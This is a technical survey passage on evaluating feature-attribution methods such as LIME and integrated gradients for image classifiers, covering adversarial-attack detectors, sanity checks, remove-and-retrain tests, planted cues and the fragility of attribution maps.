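*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It then computes the interquartile range of these drops, the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles. This range is usually wider for attacked images. To catch attacks that leave the network very confident, the full detector repeats the measurement for neurons in the middle layers and combines the results with logistic regression.

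The researchers tried six attacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, the detector found more than 95% of attacked images in most tests in which it had trained on the same attack. Its performance was less consistent when the attacks differed, as these results for one CIFAR-10 network show:

| Attack used for training | Attack used for testing | Attacked images found |
|---|---|---|
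| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Projected gradient descent | 65% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Fast gradient sign | 37% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 97% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 34% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that gives the wrong class a chosen lead over the true one. When this lead was small, the detector missed about two thirds of the attacks. However, after training only on Carlini-Wagner examples, it detected 99% of the attacks from each of three other methods.

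Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid training on attacked images in *PASA*. Their method adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits and the integrated gradients change. It flags the image if either change falls outside a range set using 5,000 clean images. However, the researchers chose the noise level that detected attacks best, so they still used some attacked images during development.

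They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. PASA's average AUC over five attack methods, most of them tested at several strengths, ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 depending on the dataset and network. Detection rates for a single attack method could differ widely between networks. With thresholds set to flag 1% of clean images, PASA found 82.2% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, 6.8% on another and 2.1% on a network for handwritten digits.

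Bhusal and colleagues also tested a simplified version of ML-LOO, which measured the interquartile range of integrated gradients at the output layer only. Its average AUC was 0.90 for handwritten digits but only 0.51 and 0.61 for the two CIFAR-10 networks. This suggests that the spread of a single map does not reliably indicate an attack, though it is not a fair test of the full detector.

False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacked, and a detector finds 82% of those while flagging 1% of clean images. It would flag 82 attacked images and about 1,000 clean ones. Attackers who know how such detectors work have also defeated them.

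### Why detecting an attack does not explain it

A detector can work without information about which pixel changes mattered. For example, shuffling all the pixels in a map doesn't change its interquartile range, so the range cannot show where an attack acted. A second classifier trained on whole maps has this information, but it still outputs only "attacked" or "clean".

The measured difference may also have little to do with the cue the attacker exploited. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks tend to move images into unstable regions near a decision boundary, where removing a pixel has a large effect. An ambiguous but genuine photograph could lie in such a region too.

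PASA's second measurement may partly repeat its first. For a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), Bhusal and colleagues derive that

IG_i = [f(x) − f(b)] · (x_i − b_i) · w_i / (w · (x − b))

The total attribution rises and falls with the score, so attributions can change under noise simply because the score does. Such a change shows that the network reacts to noise, which is useful for detection, but it doesn't identify a weak cue.

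The difference between attacked and clean images also doesn't always go in the same direction. *Explaining Away Attacks* found smaller attributions on attacked images, while ML-LOO found more widely spread ones. In the PASA experiments, noise changed the logits and attributions of attacked digits more than those of clean digits, but on CIFAR-10 it changed those of attacked images less. The researchers suggest that attacked photographs lie far from the training data, where slightly more noise has little effect. An analyst therefore can't assume that an unusually large or small value means the same thing in different models.

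An analyst can investigate what kind of weakness an attack exploited by testing its perturbations on newly trained networks. If the perturbations often fool these networks too, the attack probably uses patterns that many models learn from the data. If they almost never do, the attack more likely depends on a peculiarity of one network, as Nakkiran's attacks did. The analyst needs a set of attacked images from the same source for this test, because even standard attacks with a per-pixel limit failed on a new network almost half the time.

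## Testing an attribution before relying on it

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so an analyst cannot compare a result with it. Each available check tests for one kind of error. It makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes and save those that require new networks or specially built data for conclusions that depend on them.

### Surrogate fit, completeness and repeated runs

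The first number to check with LIME is R², which measures how well the surrogate fits. For the toy classifier f = x1·x2 + x3 at the input (2, 2, 1), R² was 0.69 when all combinations had equal weight. This low value correctly indicates that a linear surrogate does not capture all of the classifier's behavior.

A high R² can be misleading because it depends on the kernel. If each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by 0.1, R² rises to 0.95, even though the classifier is the same. The surrogate fits copies that lack a single feature much better, but when x1 and x2 are both missing, it predicts −2.3 while the classifier's score is 1. An analyst interested in several changes at once should compare the surrogate's prediction with the classifier's score for that combination.

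For integrated gradients, the completeness gap shows when the computation used too few steps, but not when the baseline was badly chosen or the score was wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness built in pass this check trivially, so a small gap is little evidence that the right features got the credit. A run with more steps is a better reference. In Sarpong and Commey's example report for an image classifier, the integration error with 200 steps is below 1%, measured against a run with 2,000 steps.

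Running LIME repeatedly reveals sampling noise but not errors that every run shares, such as a poor choice of bins. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline returns the same numbers each time, so repeating it helps only if the analyst changes something, such as the number of steps.

### Removing the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes features in order of attribution, highest first, and records how fast the score falls. If removing the top features hardly changes the score, either the ranking is wrong or other features carry the same information.

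Interactions between features complicate the result. In the toy classifier, with removed features set to 0, removing x1, x2 and x3 in that order takes the score from 5 to 1, then 1, then 0. Removing x2 has no effect once x1 is gone. Removing x1, x3 and x2 takes the score from 5 to 1, then 0, then 0. Because the score falls faster in the second order, a deletion test favours ranking x2 last, even though x1 and x2 play identical roles in the formula.

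Deletion is also only one way to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers three, which can disagree:

- infidelity, the error when the attribution is used to predict changes in the output;
- comprehensiveness, the drop in the output after the top features are removed;
- sufficiency, the drop when only the top features remain.

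Even infidelity alone can rank two attributions in either order, depending on which removals are tested. For the toy classifier, LIME's narrow-kernel weights (4, 4, 1) are accurate for single removals, while (2, 2, 1) is accurate for removing x1 and x2 together. The better attribution is the one accurate for the removals the analyst cares about.

What replaces the removed features matters as much in deletion tests as it does in LIME. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, from theory and examples, that this choice strongly affects how deletion tests rank attribution methods. A published ranking therefore applies only to the replacement used to produce it.

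Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran a deletion test on three image networks, blurring the 30 highest-rated regions in each of 1,000 photographs. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than integrated gradients. These methods violate axioms that integrated gradients satisfies, so satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a good result in a deletion test.

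Recent benchmarks that include LIME give no simple ranking either. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME scored 0.93 in the pointing game, which measures how often the highest-rated point lies on the labelled object, and integrated gradients scored 0.64. On two pixel-removal measures, where lower is better, LIME scored 6.37 and 5.99, integrated gradients 6.27 and 5.83, and a plain gradient 6.33 and 5.91. LIME was much better than integrated gradients at finding the object, but neither method clearly beat the plain gradient at finding the pixels the network depended on. Sarpong and Commey warn that tests like the pointing game confuse what looks plausible with what the model uses.

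The same method can also do well on one dataset and poorly on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation that is about 0 for random attributions. LIME scored 0.71 for models of Californian house prices and 0.31 for models of wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated. An analyst should therefore run a deletion test on the model under investigation instead of relying on a method's reputation.

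### Retraining after the removal

As Sundararajan and colleagues objected, the score in a deletion test may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

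ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the pixels that an attribution method rates highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution method is good, removing these pixels should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. It deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

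On three collections of photographs, integrated gradients, plain gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine attributions for several noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squares of those attributions, and the other takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that integrated gradients did poorly on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

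These results do not prove that the integrated gradients maps were wrong about the original networks, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and a new network can often fill in scattered gaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by removing half of each bird photograph, without using the network to choose which pixels to remove. New networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle.

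ROAR therefore favours blurry maps, whose highest-rated pixels lie next to each other. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A simpler filter that also thickens the highlighted areas improved it in 74. The researchers found the same bias in ROAD, a later variant of the test. The CIFAR-10 study independently supports this, since smoothing one method's maps raised its performance to that of the best methods.

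Song and colleagues also give an example of how a map can score better while containing less information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label depends only on the first. An accurate map highlights whichever pixel the network uses, which is sometimes the second. A map that always highlights the first pixel cannot distinguish between networks, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

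ROAR also grades a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot check the map of one attacked image. It takes a lot of computation too. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal on three datasets, and trained five networks for each combination, 1,350 in all. If the original input is available, undoing the attacker's changes is a better test, because the resulting images stay close to both the original and the attacked one.

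### Scrambling the model

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones in stages, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise the training images, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

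Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Plain gradients passed. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

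The multiplication by x_i − b_i explains this. In a linear model with a black baseline, each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight. Even with random weights, bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative contributions, while black pixels get zero. A map of absolute values for a handwritten digit on a black background therefore shows the digit regardless of what the network has learned. An analyst should keep the signs and compare the map with one from a scrambled copy of the network before drawing conclusions from a recognisable shape.

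Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing both tests, which fits the signed rankings but not the maps of absolute values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. Sarpong and Commey's table has no published result for LIME. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so its weights should change when the outputs do, but the patch boundaries come from the image and would be the same for any network.

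Later work weakened the case for using this test to rank methods. Binder and colleagues proved that, under the usual measure of similarity, uninformative noise gets an almost perfect score because two noisy maps have nothing in common, which favours noisy gradient methods. The researchers also showed that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still determine which details of the image get through, and some networks have connections that bypass the scrambled layer. In one such network, the logits before and after scrambling a late layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

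Binder and colleagues therefore recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether scrambling has any effect. Whether a method fails can also depend on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. The test can detect a map that merely redraws the image, but passing it does not show that the map credits the right pixels.

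### Planting the answer

Researchers can get closer to a known answer by building data in which they control what a classifier has to use. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) introduced BlockMNIST, whose images consist of two stacked blocks. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern in every image. The digit is on top in half of the images and on the bottom in the rest.

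Each image contained one block with a digit and one meaningless block. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, as did five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

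The researchers suspected that the maps were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they always put the digit at the top, and the ordinary networks' maps then highlighted only the digit. They also proved, for a simplified version of the task, that an ordinary network can have equally large gradients at every position where the informative block might appear.

Part of the credit given to the empty block may accurately describe local sensitivity, since a digit there would matter. But it is misleading about what decided this image's class. An analyst looking for a sticker that could appear anywhere should therefore expect an ordinary network's map to highlight places without a sticker, and should test each highlighted place by covering it.

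The same paper also adapted ROAR by training new networks on only the highest-rated or only the lowest-rated pixels and comparing their accuracy. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest when less than about 40% of the image remained. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-rated pixels were more useful than the lowest-rated. ROAR's bias toward compact regions may partly explain this difference, but it cannot explain the BlockMNIST result, which required no retraining.

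A backdoor provides another kind of planted answer. Someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and labels those images with one class, so the network learns to choose that class whenever the trigger is present. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, due to Bastings and colleagues. It inserts a shortcut word into the training data, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and measures whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. The confirmation matters because a model may ignore a planted cue, in which case a low attribution would be correct.

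How easy a trigger is to find also depends on its form. A single word that decides the class is easy to find. But if a trigger covers five image patches and works only when all five are present, LIME with its default sampling gives each patch only about 1/16 of the effect, as in the shape detector that Garreau and Mardaoui studied.

### Adversarial changes as known answers

Adversarial attacks can be used to test attributions because the researchers know what they changed. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) compares LIME with gradient methods in this way on five image networks. The researchers attacked whole photographs and used each method to explain the resulting wrong class. For integrated gradients, they scored each patch of the image by averaging the absolute contributions of its pixels. They then added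 the perturbation to the clean photograph only in the three patches that each method rated highest, and counted how often the network's decision changed.

They tried two ways of dividing the image, into 16 equal rectangles or into about 11 superpixels that follow its contours:

| Network | LIME, superpixels | Integrated gradients, superpixels | LIME, rectangles | Integrated gradients, rectangles |
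|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 52.2% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 40.9% | 28.1% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 27.2% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 22.4% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 15.0% |

LIME had a clear lead over integrated gradients with superpixels and almost none with rectangles. This may be because the researchers averaged the integrated gradients values within each patch. LIME's weight measures the effect of a whole patch, so it tends to favour large patches, which also contain more of the perturbation. Averaging removes the influence of size, which puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage when patches differ in size but not when they are equal. Summing the signed contributions in each patch would have been closer to what LIME measures.

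The rates for superpixels are also higher partly because three of 11 patches cover about 27% of an image, while three of 16 rectangles cover 19%. For most networks, three patches were usually not enough to change the decision. Since the attack covered the whole image, there may have been no small set of patches responsible, in which case this result doesn't show a flaw in the attribution method.

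Hoedt and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They kept the perturbation only in the one, three or five patches where it was strongest and selected the images where this still changed the decision, so they knew which patches were responsible. When only one patch was perturbed, every method missed it in most images. In a similar test on a network that detects singing in music, LIME found the single altered segment in fewer than half of 52 cases.

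For comparison, they also chose the patches with the largest perturbation, without using attribution. For the whole-image attacks, the standard attribution methods did about as well as this rule or slightly better. For the singing detector, the rule did much better than LIME. Attribution therefore added little to what anyone with both the original and perturbed inputs could measure directly.

The black baseline explains these failures more simply than faulty attribution does. With that baseline, integrated gradients explained why the wrong class scored higher on this image than on a black one, and unaltered parts of a photograph can also raise that score. With the original photograph as the baseline, integrated gradients gives every unaltered patch exactly zero, so it cannot credit the wrong region. Analysts who have only the attacked input risk the same failures, which is another reason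 to find the original.

Finding a planted cue shows only that a method can find similar cues. Planted cues are usually strong and compact, while many natural ones are weak, overlap with others or work only in combination. On BlockMNIST, attribution succeeded when the digit stayed in one position but failed when the position varied. Before looking for a suspected weakness, an analyst can plant a cue of similar size, strength and position in a copy of the training data. If the method cannot find that cue in a model known to use it, failing to find the suspected one is little evidence that the weakness is absent.

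### Comparing methods

Many practitioners compare several attribution methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, the order of those features and the signs of their attributions. All but one thought the attribution values could not be compared directly between methods.

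The researchers turned these concerns into measures of agreement and compared six methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement requires it to have the same sign. These measures need a comparison with chance. For example, the researchers compared the top five of seven features in a dataset about criminal defendants. Two random selections of five features from those seven would share 71% on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

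The methods agreed less on text. For a network that sorts news articles, the researchers compared the top 11 words from each method, and for most pairs of methods fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, had a correlation of 0.001. These two correlations can't be compared fairly because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a small number of patches, while the gradient methods ranked individual pixels.

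Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence when they share assumptions. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide patches and fit a linear model, so an unsuitable replacement colour can distort both results. Integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed strongly on the tables, but both give no credit to a feature whose value equals the baseline of zero. Even methods that work differently can agree on a contribution that doesn't match the effect of removing the feature. In the toy classifier, LIME and integrated gradients both give x1 a contribution of 2, but removing x1 lowers the score by 4.

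Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, since a gradient and a contribution measure different things. In a separate online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed participants either resolving disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them. Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same score and use the same features, then compares their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. Only a disagreement that remains after these steps is evidence about the methods or the model. For an attack, the analyst can then restore the disputed changes and measure the effect on the margin.

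### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. The items that matter most after an attack are listed here with the details an analyst would need to give:

| Checklist item | Details for an attacked input |
|---|---|
| Model and score | The exact version of the model, and whether the attribution explains a logit, a probability or the margin |
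| Features and display | Pixels, patches, words or columns, and whether the map shows signed or absolute values |
| Baseline | The original input if available, otherwise the substitute and its score |
| Missing features | What replaced each removed part |
| Approximation | Number of steps or copies, random seeds, completeness gap or R², and variation between runs |
| Randomisation test | Whether the signed map changed when the weights were scrambled |
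| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, with the replacement used in any deletion test |
| Known failures | Those likely in this setting, such as correlated features or a cue that can appear in several places |

The checklist covers attributions in general, so it does not require an experiment on the attacker's changes. An analyst should add one by undoing the highest-rated changes and reporting how far the margin falls, then doing the same for an equal number of low-rated changes of similar size as a control.

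## Why a correctly computed attribution can still mislead

Two inputs that look alike and get the same classification can have very different attributions, so an attribution map for one image may not apply to similar images. Attributions also reduce a model's behaviour to one number per feature, and models that behave in opposite ways can have the same attributions. Using more steps in Integrated Gradients or more perturbed copies in LIME solves neither problem.

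### Maps that change while the decision stays the same

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) looked for small changes to photographs that alter the attribution map but not the predicted class. It used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small image network classified correctly, and computed maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Changing each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, was enough to alter the maps drastically. In a photograph of a truck, such a change moved the highest attributions to a cloud above the truck, although the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but still vulnerable.

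Even random noise of this size left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-rated pixels in the top 1,000, whichever method the researchers used. The overall shape of the maps changed little, however.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can change an image's attribution map to one chosen in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its map matched that of a cat. The same manipulation worked for six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically changed by only about 0.001.

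Ghorbani and colleagues stress that these results do not show that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at exactly one input, and the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs. A map of one image therefore may not describe the images around it.

### Why gradients turn so quickly

All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. When an input changes but its score doesn't, the input moves along the surface, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. On a circular contour with a radius of 1, a step of 0.01 turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees, but on one with a radius of 0.01, the same step turns it by about 57 degrees.

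Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound for gradient maps, with each gradient scaled to a length of 1:

change in the map ≤ |λ_max| · d

Here λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface near the input, and d is the distance between the two inputs measured along the surface. On a strongly curved surface, this distance can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images can have very different maps.

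The surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature has no limit. The researchers therefore proved the bound for networks that use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. A parameter β controls how close the approximation is, and the largest possible curvature grows in proportion to β.

Having many features can also make the attribution map easier to change. Ghorbani and colleagues studied a score of the form g(w · x), where w is a list of weights and g is a curved function. As in a linear classifier, many tiny changes that match the signs of the weights add up to a large shift in w · x. The slope of g can be very different after this shift, which changes the gradient and therefore the map.

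This simple model does not fully explain the experiments, because its gradient entries all scale by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of features unchanged. A network combines many such units with different weights. A perturbation can strengthen some units and weaken others, changing the ranking but leaving the total score almost the same. Consistent with this, the researchers found that in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the changes that most disturbed the map tended to be nearly perpendicular to those that most affected the score.

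Integrated gradients averages many gradients, which cancels some of these fluctuations. But Bhusal and colleagues show that, in a one-layer model, the stability of both integrated gradients and plain gradients depends on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights.

### Why smoothing helps

The gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Averaging the gradient over random shifts of the input between −1 and 1 gives 0.495 at an input of −0.01 and 0.505 at 0.01, so the average changes by 0.01 instead of 1. SmoothGrad averages gradients in the same way for a whole image.

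For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that averaging the gradient over a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version of the network. This suggests that a map can be smoothed with less computation by replacing each ReLU with a softplus function only while computing the attribution. This takes one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. In their experiments, both methods recovered the original maps from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but that map is substantially harder to manipulate.

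However, a smoothed map describes an average over a neighbourhood, or a slightly different network. If an attack works because the score changes abruptly near one input, smoothing may hide the behaviour the analyst is looking for. Instead of smoothing the map, a developer can reduce the network's curvature during training, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) investigates.

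### A dispute over how to measure the change

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that the usual measures exaggerate how much an attribution map has changed. If every top-rated pixel shifts one place to the left, the old and new sets of top pixels may have little overlap, even though the two maps look almost the same to a person. They proposed counting a top pixel as a match if it lies within a few pixels of a top pixel in the other map.

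For integrated gradients on two collections of small images, allowing a shift of one pixel raised the measured overlap after an attack on the maps from about 40% to more than 90%. For ImageNet photographs with random noise, allowing a shift of three pixels raised it from 26% to 71%.

The more tolerant measure also makes it easier for unrelated maps to match. If 1,000 pixels are scattered at random across a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the 7-by-7 squares around them cover about 62% of it. Two unrelated maps with top pixels scattered this way would therefore score about 62%, compared with 2% under the strict measure. The chance level is lower if the top pixels cluster, but a score of 71% is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level.

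The researchers also asked people to compare pairs of maps and reported that 70% of the responses supported the tolerant measure. This is weak evidence because they counted some responses as support even when the participant had noticed a difference between the maps.

The criticism is convincing for random noise, which leaves the general shape of an attribution map intact, but it does not account for the strongest manipulations, such as moving attributions from a truck to a cloud, which shifts them by more than a few pixels.

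Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarial training made integrated gradients more stable on small datasets but not on ImageNet. With random noise on ImageNet, the strict overlap was 26% for an ordinary network and 19% for an adversarially trained one.

### Stability on newer image networks

The early experiments used older networks, but newer ones have the same problem. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) substantially changed the explanations for ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 while barely changing the predicted probabilities. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and its explanations were easier to change. The attack used only the model's predictions and explanations, so keeping a network's weights secret does not prevent it.

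Anani, Lorenz and colleagues tried to guarantee that individual pixels keep their importance in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Their method adds random noise to an image 100 times and records whether each pixel stays in the highest-rated share. A pixel that does so consistently provably keeps its place in the smoothed map under any perturbation below a certain size. They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. They could certify almost nothing for plain gradients and integrated gradients at the level of pixels. RISE, which like LIME hides random parts of the image, did best.

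The lack of a guarantee shows that the ranking of individual pixels depends heavily on noise. It doesn't prove that a tiny change would alter the map, because the test adds noise far larger in total than the perturbations it certifies against.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured the stability of several methods on recent networks. They applied 50 small random perturbations to each of 100 photographs and recorded the largest change in the map. The relative measure also takes into account the size of the map and of the perturbation. Lower values are better:

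| Network | Integrated gradients, absolute | SmoothGrad, absolute | Integrated gradients, relative | SmoothGrad, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.113 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.044 | 134.2 | 16.8 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.038 | 42.1 | 40.3 |

Much of SmoothGrad's apparent gain in stability comes from its maps having smaller values. It looks far more stable by the absolute measure, but by the relative measure it has a clear advantage only on EVA-02. It also did worse than integrated gradients in all three tests of whether the highest-rated pixels matter to the network, on all six networks with detailed results in the paper.

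Stability is therefore a poor goal on its own. A map that gives every pixel the same value is perfectly stable but useless. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that Attention Rollout, a method for transformers, produced very stable but nearly flat maps on ViT-B/16. Myana and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness, even though their own method produces much more stable maps.

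### What unstable maps mean after an attack

An analyst should expect the attribution maps of an attacked image and its original to differ greatly, even if most of the perturbation had nothing to do with the error. To see how much difference is normal, the analyst can add random noise of the same size as the perturbation to the original image and compute another map. The attacker may also have chosen the perturbation to distort the map, not only to fool the classifier. Undoing the attacker's changes and rerunning the classifier avoids both problems because it measures the classifier's scores directly.

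A developer can also deliberately build a biased model that looks harmless when explained with LIME, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed.

### Opposite behaviour with the same attribution

A stable attribution can still lack the information an analyst needs. Consider two models with a single feature, a straight line and a curve, at the input 1 with a baseline of 0:

| | f(x) = x | f(x) = 3x − 2x² |
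|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | −1 |
| Score at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models, because each model's score rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which will happen.

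An attribution can also change when the model's behavior near the input does not, because it depends on the score at the baseline. If the first model's score at 0 were −5 instead of 0, its attribution would be 6, even if nothing about the model changed near the input.

### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorem concerns one feature of one input. The analyst chooses a range around the feature's current value and two ways the model's output might change as the feature varies within it, such as a particular rising curve and a particular falling one. The analyst must then decide which of the two the model follows, using only the attribution.

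Two numbers describe how well a decision rule works. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly chooses the first behaviour, for whichever model with that behaviour is hardest to classify. Sensitivity is the same probability for the second behaviour. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, and any decision rule based on its output, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

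A coin toss gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always choosing the first behaviour gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Both strategies ignore the model and already reach the limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing.

A method is "linear" here if, whenever the score is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

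The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature is continuous and can vary beyond the chosen range, and the baseline gives it at least some chance of having a value outside that range. A black image normally meets this condition for a bright pixel.
- The possible models include those that follow either curve inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions if the chosen curves are themselves piecewise linear.

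The proof shows that, under these assumptions, any behaviour inside the range can occur with any attribution for the feature. The researchers keep the chosen curve inside the range and change the function outside it until the attribution has the desired value. They can construct two models with opposite behaviour and the same attribution, so any rule based on the attribution gives the same result for both. If the analyst knows that the model is linear, this construction is impossible and the theorem does not apply.

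### How often attributions fail in practice

The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show that integrated gradients misleads users about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time.

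They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost all tests, the predictions were little better than random guessing.

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. But the image tests evaluated single pixels, so they do not show how well the methods work on a whole patch or object.

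The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. The researchers prove that, for small enough changes, a gradient always shows whether a smooth model is sensitive to a feature. In the example above, the gradients of 1 and −1 correctly distinguish the two models. A gradient can still mislead about larger changes. For the curve, the gradient of −1 correctly shows that lowering the feature slightly from 1 raises the score, but once the feature falls below 0.5, the score is lower than it was at 1.

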